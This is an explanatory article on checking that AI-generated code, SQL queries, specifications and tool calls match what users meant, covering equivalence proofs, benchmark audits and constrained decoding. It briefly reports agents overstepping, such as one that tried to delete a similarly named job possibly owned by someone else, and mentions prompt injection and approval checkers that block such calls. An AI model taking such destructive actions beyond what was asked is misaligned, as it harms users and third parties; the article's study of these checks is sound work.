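# Checking That AI-Generated Code, Queries and Tool Calls Match What the User Meant

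## What it means for a formal action to match a request

Large language models turn requests in ordinary language into *formal actions*, which are outputs that a machine can execute or check. For example, a model might write a database query when a manager asks for last month's unpaid invoices, or write code when a programmer describes a function. Coding agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps on a real machine, also issue tool calls. These are structured commands that run a program, edit a file or send data to another service. Models also write *specifications*, precise and machine-checkable statements of what a program must do, ranging from a single test to a full logical contract.

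Some failures are easy to notice, such as code that does not compile or a query that names a table that does not exist. It is much harder to notice an action that is well formed and runs without error but does something the user did not mean. Researchers and companies have built several kinds of check for this, from logical solvers to prompts for user approval. Whether a check can catch an error depends on where the mismatch between the request and the action arose.

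### From intent to executed action

The path from a wish to its effect has four links: the intent, the request, the formal action and the executed action.

An *intent* is what the user wants to happen, including the parts that the user never says. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats an intent as the set U of all programs in the target language that the user would accept. U usually has many members, because there are many ways to do a job and some extra steps do no harm. For example, someone who wants to copy a code repository with the tool git would also accept a program that first installs git on a machine that already has it. A program p is correct exactly when it belongs to U. No computer can test this directly, because only the user knows U, and a user who cannot program cannot test it by reading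 p.

Users may not have fully decided what they want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people refine what they want once they see results. A manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Better wording would not have helped, because the manager had no view on approval when making the request. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of systems in which people and AI create things together, separates this case from the more familiar one, where the user has decided on a detail but does not state it.

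The *request* is the wording of the intent, and it nearly always leaves something out. Councilman and colleagues work with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers, and give the example "create a file at /some/path". The user hasn't specified the file's contents, owner or access permissions, though they probably have some of these in mind. A request can also be ambiguous without lacking anything obvious. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean duplicating the file on the remote machine, sending it there from the controlling machine, or fetching it back. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified tasks, classifies missing or ambiguous information by whether it concerns the goal, the context or the constraints.

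A clear request can still produce the wrong *formal action*. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should remove the first element of an array. Its contract looks right except that it requires the result to equal the original from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position, which drops the last element instead of the first. Tool calls go wrong in a similar way when an agent guesses a missing detail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

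At the last link, software between the model and the target program can alter a call after the model emits it, as when console.log("test") arrives as console.log(test) in an example from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*

A formal action is *faithful* when its meaning matches the request. Matching the user's intent is a stronger condition, and a faithful action can fail it when the request expresses the intent poorly. For example, if a user asks only for a file at /some/path, an action that creates the file with the wrong owner is faithful, but the file may be useless to the user.

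### The intent gap in one small program

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. The gap is as old as software, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it. Models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right even when it is wrong. A human developer who is unsure what a customer means can also ask, or draw on knowledge of the business. A model that does neither defaults to the most common reading in its training data.

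Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". The user may want a single copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. A typical model writes this in one line of Python, list(dict.fromkeys(numbers)), which works because a Python dictionary cannot hold the same key twice and keeps its keys in order of first appearance. The user may instead want to discard every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A program for this reading keeps a number only if it occurs exactly once in the list.

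Both programs run without warnings. They give the same output on a list with no repeats, such as [1,2,3], so a tester who tried only such lists would never learn that there were two readings.

A *postcondition*, a statement that must hold of the output whenever a function finishes, can distinguish between the readings. Lahiri writes two assertions for the reading that discards repeated numbers: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. The output [1,2,3,4] fails the first assertion because 2 occurs twice in the input. Without the second assertion, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, so the specification would be true but too weak. The output [4,3,1] satisfies both assertions, so a user who cares about order would need to specify that too.

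The postcondition turns a vague sentence into an explicit choice that a person can make, but it doesn't establish which reading the user had in mind. If a model writes both the postcondition and the code from the same misreading, the code will satisfy the postcondition even though both are wrong.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished validation ("am I building the right product?") from verification ("am I building the product right?"). The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Boehm's distinction in the short form quoted here.

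Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, distinguish verification from validation by what is compared. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a program and its specification, while validation compares a description with people's actual needs and so always involves human judgment. They add that "specification" is a role, not a type of document. An engineer can check a detailed design against an overall design, and then use the detailed design as the specification for checking code. In the same way, a database query written by a human expert can serve as the specification for a query written by a model.

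In the duplicates example, verification can show that the one-line program keeps one copy of each number in any list, while validation checks whether the user wanted that.

Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can answer this question. Suppose someone has translated the request into a specification s as well as anyone could. If the request was a decent description, the set of programs that s allows contains all of U, but it is usually larger because the user left things unsaid. A verifier can show that program p lies in the larger set. Neither the request nor s can settle whether p also lies in U, because any detail that would separate the two sets is missing from the request. Otherwise it would already be in s. Lahiri reaches the same conclusion by noting that code can be tested against a specification, but the only independent standard for a specification is what the user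 has in mind.

Krentsel and colleagues doubt that a model of the user's judgment could replace the user. A model that learns from the user's past decisions might match all of them and still differ from the user on the next case, and a model written by hand would have to capture how people apply unspoken knowledge and change their minds. This seems right as a reason not to be certain that a model would agree with the user, but experiments are needed to find out whether one could be good enough for ordinary use.

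The user's authority also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Debian's name for the Python package numpy is python3-numpy, and a user who doesn't know this could approve a specification with the wrong name. Councilman and colleagues therefore want the text that users confirm to contain only concepts that users already know, with a trusted knowledge base supplying the package names.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes four gaps between what people need and what a program does. The *requirement gap* lies between what people need and the written specification, and the *conformance gap* between the specification and the program. Lahiri's intent gap covers both. The *evaluation gap* lies between the specification and the tests that the agent building the program can see, which check only part of the specification. The *model gap* lies between the assumed environment and the real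 one. For example, a proof that data survive a crash may assume that a storage device behaves in a way that it does not. Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap.

### What each check compares

*Equivalence checking* compares two formal objects, typically a model's query and a *reference answer*, the human-written query that a benchmark treats as correct. Benchmarks often just run both queries on one test database, where their results can match by chance. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a solver to search all databases up to a set size for one on which the results differ.

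*Constrained decoding* restricts a model's output as the model generates it. At each step, software blocks any next token (a word fragment) that would break a grammar, a schema or a type rule, without checking whether the token fits the user's request.

A *judge* is a language model that checks whether the formal action matches the request. The simplest way is to give it both and have it compare them directly. Amster and colleagues worry that reading "sort a list" first biases a judge toward finding sorting in the code. *Back-translation* avoids this by having a model that never sees the request translate the formal action into plain English. A judge then compares that translation with the request.

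In *specification extraction*, a model derives tests or postconditions from the request. A test runner or prover then checks the program against them, so the check can be no better than the extracted specification.

An *approval checker* decides in the user's place whether an agent's tool call may run. The one in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code compares the call with the user's messages and a list of rules, without seeing the agent's explanations or earlier tool outputs. If a user asks to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the remote server, the checker should block the call, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

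*User confirmation* is the only method that checks against the intent itself. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) distinguishes two approaches: asking the user clarifying questions before generating code, and asking for feedback on generated tests. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, takes the second approach and picks tests on which its candidate programs disagree. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it shows the user the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] and asks whether the output should be [2,2]. Answering "no" rules out the programs that keep duplicates.

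### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can pass a wrong action or reject a right one. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong actions that it passes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right actions that it rejects. Anthropic calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose that a model produces 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and that a checker sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

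| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Checker rejects | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%.

Neither rate is very informative alone, because a checker can get a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything or a false-alarm rate of zero by passing everything. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. The checker in the table is right 93.5% of the time, but a checker that passed all 1,000 actions would be right 90% of the time without catching any mismatches.

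The share of rejections that are false alarms also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, the same two rates would give 8 justified rejections and about 50 false alarms. Pezzè and Young warn that people can find real faults among a few spurious reports but cannot cope with a long list that is mostly spurious. Anthropic describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which users who face too many prompts stop reading what they approve.

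Some error is unavoidable when checking programs. Pezzè and Young trace this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts; most interesting questions about program behaviour have the same difficulty. Exhaustive testing is impractical even for a function that adds two 32-bit integers, because its 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs would take nearly six centuries to test at one per nanosecond. Designers can still choose which kind of error to accept. Testing can pass faulty programs, while many automated analyses can reject correct ones.

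Both rates also depend on who decides which actions are wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues discuss a question about how many male patients with a certain diagnosis, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. One query counts patients, which makes sense for someone interested in people. Another counts examinations, so a patient with two examinations counts twice. This makes sense for someone interested in the hospital's workload. If a checker rejects the patient count, the rejection is scored as a caught error when the annotator's reference answer counts examinations, and as a false alarm when it counts patients.

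Several kinds of evidence bear on these checks, and none can replace the others. A proof covers every input within its stated bounds, but it depends on the specification or reference answer being right. Expert audits examine whether it is right, though experts can also misread a question, and they usually have time only for a sample. Experiments on labelled examples can measure how often a check accepts wrong actions and rejects right ones, but the rates apply only to the models and examples tested. Researchers also often make the wrong examples by altering correct ones, and these may not resemble the mistakes that models make unprompted. User studies can show whether people notice a mismatch when they see it, but typically have few participants and short tasks. Product tests use real actions from a working system, but the company that built the checker often picks the sample and the labels.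 Usage records are larger and show what people did, but a click on "approve" does not reveal whether the person had read the command or wanted its effect. Attack tests include *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads. One successful attack proves that a check can fail, but many failed attacks are only weak evidence that it would stop a better attacker. Sion and April advise against combining these results into one trust score, because nobody yet has an empirical basis for the weights.

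## Proofs that two queries or specifications are equivalent

Two database queries are *equivalent* if they return the same result on every database they could run on. A proof can establish this, but matching results on one test database cannot. If the reference query is right and a model's query is provably equivalent to it, the model's query is also right on any database. The same reasoning applies to programs and logical specifications.

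### Why equivalence is hard to decide

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program M halts, which Turing proved impossible. Let P be a program that reads a number n and always outputs 0. Let P′ be a program that reads n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. P and P′ both always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when M never halts.

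SQL, the standard language for database queries, is more limited than a programming language, but Klopfenstein and colleagues note that the equivalence of SQL queries is also generally undecidable. This is because a table can have any number of rows. A query can test any statement built from "and", "or", "not", "every row" and "some row", and return something only if the statement is true. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of this kind is true of some finite structure, such as a database. If an algorithm could decide whether any two queries are equivalent, it could solve this problem by comparing the query that tests the statement with a query that always returns nothing.

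A search still works in one direction. If two queries differ, a search through larger and larger databases will eventually reach one that separates them. If they are equivalent, the search never ends. A *bounded* checker therefore stops at a chosen number of rows per table, and its proof covers only databases up to that size. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a bounded checker for SQL, uses this definition:

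Q₁ ≃<sub>S,C,N</sub> Q₂ &nbsp; if and only if &nbsp; ∀D. (D :: S ∧ C(D) ∧ ∀R ∈ D. |R| ≤ N) ⇒ Q₁(D) = Q₂(D)

In words, the queries Q₁ and Q₂ must give the same result on every database D that meets three conditions. D must fit the schema S, which lists the tables and the type of each column. It must obey the integrity constraints C, such as a rule that no two patients share an ID number. And no table R in D may have more than N rows.

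The bound limits the number of rows but not their contents. A single row with one integer column has infinitely many possible values, so a checker cannot try them all. Instead, it treats the cells as unknowns and passes a formula about them to an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), software that looks for values that make the formula true or proves there are none.

### From two queries to a counterexample

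Klopfenstein and colleagues illustrate the method with a table R that has two columns, id and date of birth, and these two queries:

- Q₁: `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1`
- Q₂: `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2`

With a bound of one row, the checker builds its formula as follows.

1. It creates one input row, t₁ = [x₁, x₂], where x₁ is the unknown id and x₂ the unknown date of birth.
2. It creates one possible output row for each query: t₂ = [x₃] for Q₁ and t₃ = [x₄] for Q₂. A flag, Del(t), is true when row t is absent from the result.
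3. It encodes Q₁ as (x₁ > 1 → (x₃ = x₁ ∧ ¬Del(t₂))) ∧ (x₁ ≤ 1 → Del(t₂)). If the id is above 1, the output row exists and contains that id. Otherwise the result is empty.
4. It encodes Q₂ in the same way, with 2 in place of 1, x₄ in place of x₃ and t₃ in place of t₂.
5. It adds the condition t₂ ≠ t₃, which requires the two results to differ.

The solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints at once. Both queries return nothing if x₁ is 1 or less, and both return x₁ if it is 3 or more. That leaves x₁ = 2, where Q₁ returns 2 and Q₂ returns nothing. The checker turns this solution back into a database table with a single row whose id is 2, and anyone can run both queries on it to confirm that their results differ.

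If the solver had proved that no such values exist, the queries would have been equivalent within the bound. The general formula has the same shape: Φ = Φ<sub>C</sub> ∧ Φ<sub>Q₁</sub> ∧ Φ<sub>Q₂</sub> ∧ ¬Φ<sub>⇔</sub>. The first part encodes the integrity constraints, the next two encode the queries, and the last requires their results to differ. The constraints matter because a counterexample that violates them doesn't show that the queries differ on a valid database. Over 95% of the query pairs that He and colleagues collected needed them.

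An example in the VeriEQL paper shows the kind of mistake that this search finds. The task is to recommend pages that a user's friends like and the user does not. Two queries for it differ only in how they join the table of friends to the table of liked pages. The first uses an inner join, which keeps only matching rows. The second uses a left join, which also keeps rows without a match and fills the gaps with the empty value NULL. When the user has no friends, the first query returns nothing and the second returns rows of NULLs. A test database in which every user has friends would never reveal this difference. VeriEQL reached a verdict on 77% of 24,455 query pairs, while the best earlier bounded checker did so on under 2%.

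The checker also needs a definition of "the same result". A result can be a list (where order counts), a bag (where order doesn't count but the number of copies does) or a set (where neither counts). BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about databases, compares results as sets. Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UNIQL* that this accepts queries that return the right rows in the wrong order or the wrong number of times. A proof of equivalence under BIRD's rule allows the same differences. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), another tool that evaluates queries by generating counterexamples, lets developers switch between sets and bags to see which disagreements depend on that choice.

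### What SpotIt found on BIRD

BIRD's official test runs each query on only one database, so Klopfenstein and colleagues measured how often a query passes by luck when it isn't equivalent to the reference query. They obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 BIRD questions, and extended VeriEQL to handle dates and text. For each query that passed the official test, the extended tool, SpotIt, searched for a counterexample, meaning a database with up to five rows per table on which the query and the reference gave different results. Because SpotIt's encoding of SQL is imprecise for some operations, it then ran both queries on the counterexample in SQLite, an ordinary database program. This confirmed between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples. SpotIt also tried each counterexample on the other systems' queries for the same question.

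Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points in the SpotIt paper's results table, or by 10.2 to 14.3 points when the systems share counterexamples. The paper's introduction gives a slightly different range of 11.3 to 14.2 points. CSC-SQL with the XiYanSQL model, which led under the official test, fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which means that 207 of its passing queries were not equivalent to the reference answer.

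The true number of inequivalent queries could be higher. SpotIt leaves a query's pass in place if it runs out of time or cannot encode the query, which happened for 3% to 6% of passing queries. It also misses differences that appear only with more than five rows. For example, a query for the five oldest patients and a query for the six oldest return the same rows from any patient table with at most five. However, in the one system tested with different bounds, raising the bound beyond three rows added few counterexamples. On Spider 2.0, which uses more complex SQL, SpotIt could encode only 61% of the passing queries from one system and 51% from another.

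Sometimes a model's score is lower because the reference answer is wrong. One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference answer selects rows where `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. Its author evidently meant to exclude both "-" and "+-", but the database treats a lone '+-' as false, so the condition excludes only "-". On BIRD's database, the reference answer and a model's correct query both return 28 August 1989. SpotIt built a database with one patient whose result was "+-". There, the reference answer returned that patient's birthday, while the model's query correctly returned nothing. All ten systems wrote queries for this question that differed from the reference.

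Scoring this case by SpotIt's verdict would count a correct query as wrong. The drop of 10 to 14 points therefore measures how often queries that pass BIRD's test differ from the reference, not how often the test passes wrong queries. When the researchers inspected a sample of disagreements, they judged the reference answer to be at fault more often than the model.

Some counterexamples also rely on data that would never occur. To exclude these, Klopfenstein and colleagues built a second tool, SpotIt+, which looks for regularities in the benchmark's databases, such as columns that are never empty or that contain only a few distinct values. A language model then judges which regularities would hold for other data too. It kept 1,916 of 6,264, and the solver treated those as extra constraints. With these constraints, scores fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 for an unrestricted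 search in the same experiment. The table shows the five systems that led under the official test.

| System | Official test | Any database (SpotIt, shared counterexamples) | Realistic databases (SpotIt+) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CSC-SQL, XiYanSQL | 71.3% (1st) | 57.8% (4th) | 63.4% (2nd) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.1% (1st) | 63.6% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.0% (6th) | 60.6% (5th) |
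| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4th) | 59.0% (2nd) | 63.2% (3rd) |
| CSC-SQL, 7B model | 69.2% (5th) | 58.0% (3rd) | 62.3% (4th) |

The proof depends on a judgment about what data is realistic. One question is about districts where average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The reference answer uses BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000, which wrongly includes 8000. Incomes in BIRD's database start at 8,110, so a constraint copied from the data would rule out the only value that exposes the error. The language model relaxed that constraint, and SpotIt+ found the counterexample. In another case, the model accepted a rule that a football team's speed rating is never missing, which made two ways of computing an average equivalent. If a rating is ever missing, the two queries will give different answers despite the proof.

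### Proofs against a hidden specification

A proof checked by a *proof assistant* covers inputs of any size. In Lean, one of the best-known proof assistants, people or models write programs, logical statements and proofs in a single language, and a small trusted program checks every step. However, someone has to find the proof, and a failed attempt does not show that the statement is false.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *CLEVER*, a benchmark that applies this to specifications. It adapts 161 short programming tasks from an older benchmark, HumanEval. For each task, the model reads an English description and writes a specification in Lean without seeing the human-written one, then proves that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the human-written specification.

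Equivalence here means derivability in both directions: the first specification must imply the second, and the second the first. A task that Thakur and colleagues use as an illustration shows why one direction is not enough. The function takes a list and a number w, and should return true exactly when the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. They print two specifications for it. The first says just that. The second consists of four conditions:

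- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome;
- if the result is true, the sum is at most w;
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false;
- if the sum is above w, the result is false.

They prefer the second version because a model cannot just copy it into a program. The first version implies the second version's four conditions, but those conditions do not imply the first version, because the last two only restate the first two and nothing requires the result to be true. A program that always returns false satisfies all four. Trying to derive each version from the other exposes this gap. But because the check is symmetric, a model that wrote the correct specification would fail if the weaker version were the reference.

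When CLEVER appeared, the best systems completed only 1 of its 161 tasks from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best completed 59. The difficulty of the proofs explained few of the failures. With the simplest prompt, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference on 59 tasks. Of the remaining 102, it ran out of time on 4 and found errors in its own specification on 10. It attributed 22 to a different but defensible reading of the description, and the other 66 to errors in the reference alone. After all the runs, the paper's audit listed 80 faulty references, and CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings.

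Repairing the references would not solve the whole problem. On the 80 tasks with a sound reference, Claude produced a valid specification for 77 over two runs but proved equivalence for only 61. About a fifth of the tasks with a valid specification therefore got no credit, although the agent itself judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected its judgments. The competing readings differed most often at the edges of the allowed input, which descriptions tend not to cover. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write every admissible reading of the 105 tasks that it had not yet passed with a more detailed prompt. Only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the reference, and these covered 11 tasks.

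CLEVER's theorem can also be vacuously true. The theorem is that every program that satisfies either specification on all inputs also satisfies the other on all inputs. If both specifications contradict themselves, no program satisfies either, so the theorem holds even when the contradictions are unrelated. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or requiring for each one a program that provably satisfies it.

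*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, makes a more basic objection to CLEVER: a developer who already has a correct specification has little reason to generate a second one. The objection is right about everyday use, because comparison with a reference cannot check a new request if nobody has written the answer. Comparison can still measure how well a model translates requests in general, which helps developers choose a model.

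### Agreement between several translations

Without a reference answer, a solver can still compare a model's translations with each other. The model translates the same request several times, and the solver groups the results into clusters of equivalent formulas. One cluster suggests that the request has a clear meaning, and several suggest that it may be ambiguous. (A related method translates a formula into English and back, and then has a solver compare the two ends.)

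*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) tested this at Amazon Web Services on 64 rules for configuring cloud resources. All the translations were equivalent for 44 of the rules, while the translations of the other 20 split into two or more clusters.

For example, one rule requires all "methods" in a "stage" to have logging enabled, where a stage is a deployed version of a web service and its methods are the operations it offers. Ten translations of the rule fell into four clusters. In the largest, with four translations, any methods that a stage has must all have logging. In the second largest, with three, the stage must also have at least one method. The solver can compute the exact difference between the two, which is a stage with no methods. Asking the user whether such a stage should comply is much better than giving a general warning about ambiguity.

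On Amazon's cloud it should not, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula. For a safety rule, the direction of the error matters. A formula that is too strict blocks some permitted configurations, while one that is too weak lets violations through. Acar and Goldweber therefore arrange the clusters by logical strength, in what they call an *entailment graph*. A search starts from the strictest formulas and moves to a weaker one only if a language model judges that the extra configurations it allows still obey the rule. They compared this search with three simpler methods on the 20 split rules:

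| How the method chooses | Matches the expert | Too strict | Too weak | Rejects all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest cluster | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent translation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A model judges each translation separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two methods use the same model, so the gain comes from asking it narrower questions. Twenty rules are a small sample, however. On another 152 rules, Acar and Goldweber confirmed that three of the method's choices were too weak, but they inspected only the choices that another model had flagged.

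The same experiment shows that disagreement is only a rough sign of ambiguity. A second search, which starts from the weakest formulas, finds the strongest one that the rule guarantees. For 13 of the 20 split rules, the two searches left nothing undecided between their results. In those cases the background information settled the meaning, and the other translations were too strict or too weak.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because a solver compares the formulas with each other and not with the request. If they all misread the request in the same way, the solver will correctly report that they are equivalent. Repeating the translation does little to prevent this when one model produces every version. If a model reads a sentence a particular way 99% of the time, ten independent samples will all share that reading about 90% of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.904), whether it is right or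 wrong. For example, if a user asks to "remove duplicates" and wants repeated numbers discarded altogether, ten programs that each keep one copy of every number would agree perfectly, and the user would get no warning. Acar and Goldweber report accuracy only for the 20 split rules, so their figures do not show how often the 44 unanimous ones were wrong. They acknowledge that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the translations, judged the steps of the search and flagged suspicious results, so all three stages could share a misreading.

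One logged example seems to contain such an error. The rule requires a server with a certain network setting to be "a Nitro-based instance", meaning one that runs on a particular family of Amazon hardware. The search compared two formulas. According to the log, the stricter one requires only that the server's type is not blank, and the weaker one doesn't require even that. The model rejected the weaker formula on the ground that the rule requires a type, so the search kept the stricter one. As logged, that formula would accept a server of any type, Nitro-based or not. The method depends on its strictest formulas being strict enough but doesn't check that they are, and comparing two formulas cannot reveal a requirement that both omit.

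Readings from a source that tends to make different mistakes would help more than further samples from the same model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the logical readings that the grammar allows for a sentence, and certifies a model's formula only if it is equivalent to at least one of them. Otherwise it reports that it found no match or that the check was inconclusive. A language model's biases do not affect the derived readings, so this method can catch mistakes that every sample from a model would repeat. But the grammar often allows readings that the user did not mean. "Every service must use an encryption key" could mean that all services share one key or that each may have its own. *FOL-Proof* could certify a formula for either reading, and choosing between them requires knowing what the user wants.

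## Guarantees from constrained decoding

Constrained decoding requires developers to specify which outputs are valid, but unlike most proofs of equivalence, it doesn't require a reference answer. Developers can use it to guarantee that a tool call names a real tool, that a date field holds a date, or that a finished program compiles. It doesn't guarantee that the tool, date or program is the one the user wanted.

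### How masking works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one, either at random in proportion to those probabilities or by taking the most probable. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick:

1. A checker works out, for each token, whether the output so far plus that token could still grow into a valid output.
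2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called *masking*.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the output and repeats. It allows the marker that ends the output only when the output is already valid.

As a formula, with s<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the output so far and V for the set of tokens that pass the check:

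P<sub>C</sub>(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>&lt;t</sub>) = P(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>&lt;t</sub>) · 1[s<sub>t</sub> ∈ V] / Z<sub>t</sub>

The term 1[s<sub>t</sub> ∈ V] is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and Z<sub>t</sub> is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens.

An ordinary parser or compiler cannot do the first step, because it judges only finished programs. The checker must instead recognise every beginning of a valid output. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe this set as the *prefix language* L<sup>p</sup> = {s | ∃s′: s∘s′ ∈ L}, where L is the set of valid outputs. A model's tokens also don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. For example, one token may hold a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next string. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls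 this mismatch the main source of complexity in such software, and its evaluation found published implementations that blocked tokens they should have allowed.

If the checker is correct, the guarantee follows by induction. The output starts as a valid beginning, every step keeps it one, and the end marker can appear only after a complete valid output. The guarantee does not cover an output that hits a time or token limit, because the software then returns only a valid beginning, such as a JSON object without its closing bracket. The mask can cause an output to hit the limit. In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, the mask stopped CodeLlama from calling a sort method that did not exist. The model called toString instead, then kept adding string operations to the same line and never finished the program.

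Constrained decoding predates today's coding agents. PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) checked a model's most probable next tokens with a parser that could read incomplete SQL. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) applied masking to a wider range of language tasks. Its method did not work with commercial models at the time because their providers did not reveal the token probabilities. Providers such as OpenAI now offer to apply the mask themselves.

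### When the best answer is not in the schema

Suppose that a user tells an email assistant to "deal with the old newsletters", and that the schema for the assistant's next step permits only "archive" or "delete". The model gives most of its probability to asking the user a question (the numbers are invented, and each option is one token):

| Next step | Model's probability | After masking | With "ask" in the schema |
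|---|---:|---:|---:|
| archive | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| delete | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ask | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The permitted options have a total probability of 0.20, so masking multiplies each option's probability by five. The chance of deletion rises from 5% to 25%. The assistant now has to act on a request it would probably have asked about, and its output looks the same as if the model had assigned that action a high probability before masking.

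Developers can fix this by adding "ask" to the schema, and "refuse" too if some requests should be refused. They can also record Z<sub>t</sub>, which is 0.20 in this example, before the software renormalises. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this quantity the *feasible mass* and shows that it determines how much a constraint distorts the model's output. A low value may mean that the model's preferred answer is missing from the schema.

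### Masking differs from choosing among valid outputs

In the email example, masking at least preserves the proportions, since "archive" is three times as likely as "delete" both before and after. It may not preserve them in longer outputs. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, illustrate this with a grammar that accepts 17 five-digit binary strings: the 16 that start with 1, and 00000. They asked the model Mixtral for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90% of its strings did so without the grammar, but only 30% did with masking.

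This happens because the mask checks whether a valid ending exists but not how likely the model is to write it. Both 0 and 1 can start a valid string, so the mask allows both, and the model picks each about half the time. After a 0, the only valid string is 00000, so the model must complete it, no matter how low a probability it assigns to that string.

The correct method would draw from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. To do this one token at a time, each token's probability needs an extra weight, c, which is the chance that the model would go on to write a valid output if nothing constrained it:

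Q(w<sub>i</sub> | w<sub>1:i−1</sub>) ∝ P(w<sub>i</sub> | w<sub>1:i−1</sub>) · c(w<sub>1:i</sub>)

Masking in effect replaces c, the probability that the rest of the string will be valid, with 1 whenever it is above zero. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the resulting error with a model that assigns 0 and 1 equal probability at every position. After a first 0, the next four digits must all be 0, so c is 1/16. After a first 1, anything is valid, so c is 1. The weights for the first digit are therefore 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 for 1. These weights give 00000 a probability of 1/17, the same as every other valid string, whereas masking gives it 1/2.

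No practical method can compute c exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid endings. Attempts to approximate it are called *grammar-aligned decoding*. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with c = 1, as ordinary masking does. After each sample, it works backwards through the output, subtracts the probability that led to invalid strings, and uses the improved estimates for the next sample. They prove that the estimates converge, but this can take thousands of samples.

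Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start from a masked output w instead. They cut it at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest under the mask, and accept the new version w′ with probability min{1, P(w′)q(w | w′) / P(w)q(w′ | w)}, where q is the chance of proposing one version from the other. The sum over all valid outputs cancels out of this ratio, so they don't have to compute it. Repeating the step brings the samples steadily closer to the right distribution. The simplest alternative, generating freely and discarding invalid outputs, gives the exact distribution but can be impractically slow. When they asked an 8-billion-parameter model for database test scripts, only 2 of 500 were valid.

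*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains a model by rewarding it for good outputs written under the grammar. None of these methods would help the email assistant unless someone changed its schema, because 0.75 for "archive" and 0.25 for "delete" are already the right proportions for those two options.

### From grammars to types and semantic rules

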